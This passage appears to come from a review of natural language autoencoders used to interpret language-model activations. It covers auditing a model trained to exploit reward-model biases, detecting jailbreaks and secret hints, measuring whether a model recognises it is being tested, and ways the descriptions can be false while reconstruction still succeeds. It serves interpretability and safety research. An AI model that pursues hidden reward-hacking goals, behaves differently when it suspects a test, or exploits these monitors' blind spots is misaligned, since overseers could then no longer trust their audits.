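where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. In practice, the researchers apply a logarithm to the error and penalise the verbaliser for changing its writing style too much.

The reconstruction reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

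The method has led to at least one discovery that anyone with access to the data could verify. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data, and they found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

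Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify this hidden goal without access to the model's training data, while an SAE trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. That is a better result than interpretability tools achieved in AuditBench, but it has some limits:

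- The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it had inherited what the target learned from the invented documents about reward models.
- An NLA at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.
- The researchers had extended an earlier scoring rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. They checked the new rule against their own grading of 22 reports before using it.
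- Agents that could search only the pretraining documents did well without an NLA, and adding one brought no benefit. It did help agents that could search all of the training data.

### Answering questions from a list of concepts

An NLA's reader can't tell which part of the activation led to a particular sentence. Steinhardt's team tries to make this easier with Predictive Concept Decoders, in which an encoder produces a short list of concepts and a decoder, which is a language model, reads it. Both first learn to predict the text that follows, and the decoder then learns to answer questions about the behaviour of the model being studied. The score depends on whether these predictions and answers are right. The team reports that the decoders could detect jailbreaks, secret hints and implanted concepts, and that the listed concepts became easier to describe with more training data.

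The list limits what the decoder can draw on, so an auditor can check whether an answer had any basis in the activation, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer gives the right cause. Suppose a model picks the wrong option in 100 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint pointing to that option. In 80 cases it follows the hint, and in 20 it would have made the same mistake anyway. A decoder that detects the hint and always names it as the cause would be right about the model's choice every time and about the cause 80% of the time, without any information about whether the hint made a difference. To find the cases where the decoder is wrong, researchers have to remove the hint and run the model again.

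### Identifying a state without explaining it

The NLA training objective leaves even more room for false explanations. In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction rewards a sentence for identifying an activation, whether or not it correctly describes what the activation does. Their example is a description with two parts: that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would reduce accuracy little or not at all.

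Suppose, as an extreme case, that a verbaliser writes "cats" for every activation about dogs and "dogs" for every activation about cats. A reconstructor that has learned this code can rebuild both kinds of activation perfectly, even though every description is false.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which a natural language autoencoder (NLA) was initially trained on false statements about each text. Claude wrote these statements in place of its usual best guesses. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary one. But another Claude model judged 99.3% of its claims implausible, meaning that they didn't fit the text. Only 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims were plausible after reconstruction training, down from 21% before it.

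Claude almost always quoted the final word of the text correctly, even when it made up the rest, so the result doesn't show that completely false text is enough for good reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the closing passage about that word reached 67%. A few true details may therefore identify most of the activation while the other claims contribute little. That supports Šekrst and Geld's argument, although the claims were about the text, not what the model was doing with it.

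Training does remove some invented content. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training is much less likely to remove it.

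Larger models seem to produce more accurate descriptions. In Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. This NLA explained only 61% of the variance, less than the NLA for Qwen, whose descriptions were much less accurate, although scores for different models aren't strictly comparable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens, and they recommend reading the descriptions for themes. They also deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the trend was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that this test, too, covered only claims about the text.

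### Telling a reading from a plausible story

Any method that writes sentences might be guessing the surrounding text from the activation and then commenting on that text. Researchers can test this by keeping the text the same and changing the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three versions of the same base model read identical text, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) gave three different answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of such models and had an NLA describe the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the models. NLAs therefore pass this test, at least for a single hidden word, although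 a description that depends on the activation can still be wrong about it.

Identifying an activation is also easier than describing it. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev independently developed a similar method whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But linear probes classified the same activations better than his method did.

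Testing a claim about what an internal state does requires an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of Opus 4.6's activation after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit didn't mention the answer. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the setup, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

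These interventions show that the state affects the answer, but not that the description names the state correctly. Šekrst and Geld make this objection to the work on recognising tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 random tokens per transcript and counted a transcript as "aware" if the description of any of them mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its answers. The rate fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and it rose and fell as expected when they steered the model. But a state that represents artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark might respond the same way, even if the model has no belief about being tested.

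The counting rule also makes the percentages hard to interpret. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 4.9% of transcripts with 50 descriptions would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure flagged 4% of the ordinary coding sessions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used as a control, and they recommend using it only for comparisons.

Judging a method by its usefulness also requires comparing it with reading the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book and a writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had but couldn't report. But Claude Opus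 4.8 did much better still with only the text, so an auditor with access to a stronger model wouldn't need the NLA for these questions.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA's description reveals what caused a model's error. They showed Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark next to a wrong option, then removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge tried to determine this from the NLA's description alone. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would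 have done otherwise. If so, a better verbaliser won't help, and auditors will have to change the prompt and see what happens.

Better reconstruction won't necessarily help with other questions either. As training continued, the NLAs became worse at revealing the period of a book and the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage in which a language model acted as a judge, rewarding true statements and penalising false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can also check only claims about the text, so a false account of the model's reasons could still go unpenalised.

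Šekrst and Geld propose a check for those claims that uses the NLA. A researcher changes only the part of the description that says what the state does, and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score provides no support for that part, and the researcher should label it unverified. If it does, she can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and test whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts. They also want reports to separate this part from the rest of the description, so that readers don't mistake a good reconstruction score for evidence about the model's motives.
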